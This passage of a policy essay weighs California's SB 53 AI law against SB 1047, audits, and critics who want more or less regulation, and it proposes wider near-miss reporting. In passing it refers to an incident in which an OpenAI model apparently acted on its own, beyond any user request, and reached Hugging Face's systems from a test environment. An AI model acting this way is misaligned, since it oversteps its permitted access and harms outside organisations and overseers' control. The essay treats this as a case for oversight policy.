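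Singer and colleagues favor a law that produces the evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards but makes them disclose what they do and why. Public bodies then check the claims, and later laws can build on the findings. They do not think SB 53 is enough by itself, and want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure serious incidents are reported to the state, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

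The report discloses that several people involved now work for organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an advisory group member has moved to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the recommendations carefully, but they also reflect how few people know the subject well.

The argument depends on the state being able to verify compliance, and critics who want more regulation think it can't. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this objection. A watchdog group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex,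 and the attack on Hugging Face became known because the victim noticed it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have done better, and he told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener's claim is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack didn't qualify. The audits might have helped more than the incident definition, if an auditor had checked the isolation of the test environment beforehand.

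Those who want less regulation mostly defend SB 53's limits. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies free to experiment, and let the state write rules for demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Others would prefer no state law of this kind. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage, and that states should target harmful uses of AI instead of how companies build it. The framework rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens his point about start-ups.

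That exemption has a drawback. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has much the same limitation. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

The Reason Foundation and Carnegie arguments both depend on the state finding out when something goes wrong. People who disagree about audits or pre-release approval could therefore agree on a wider duty to report near misses, including those during testing. Reporting would be a small burden on companies compared with a month's delay, and confidential reports would bring them less bad publicity than OpenAI got from the press. Regulators would have to sort through many trivial cases, which is presumably why the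 emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. A threshold based on what a model did, such as entering another organisation's systems without permission, would keep the number of reports manageable without requiring that someone be hurt first.
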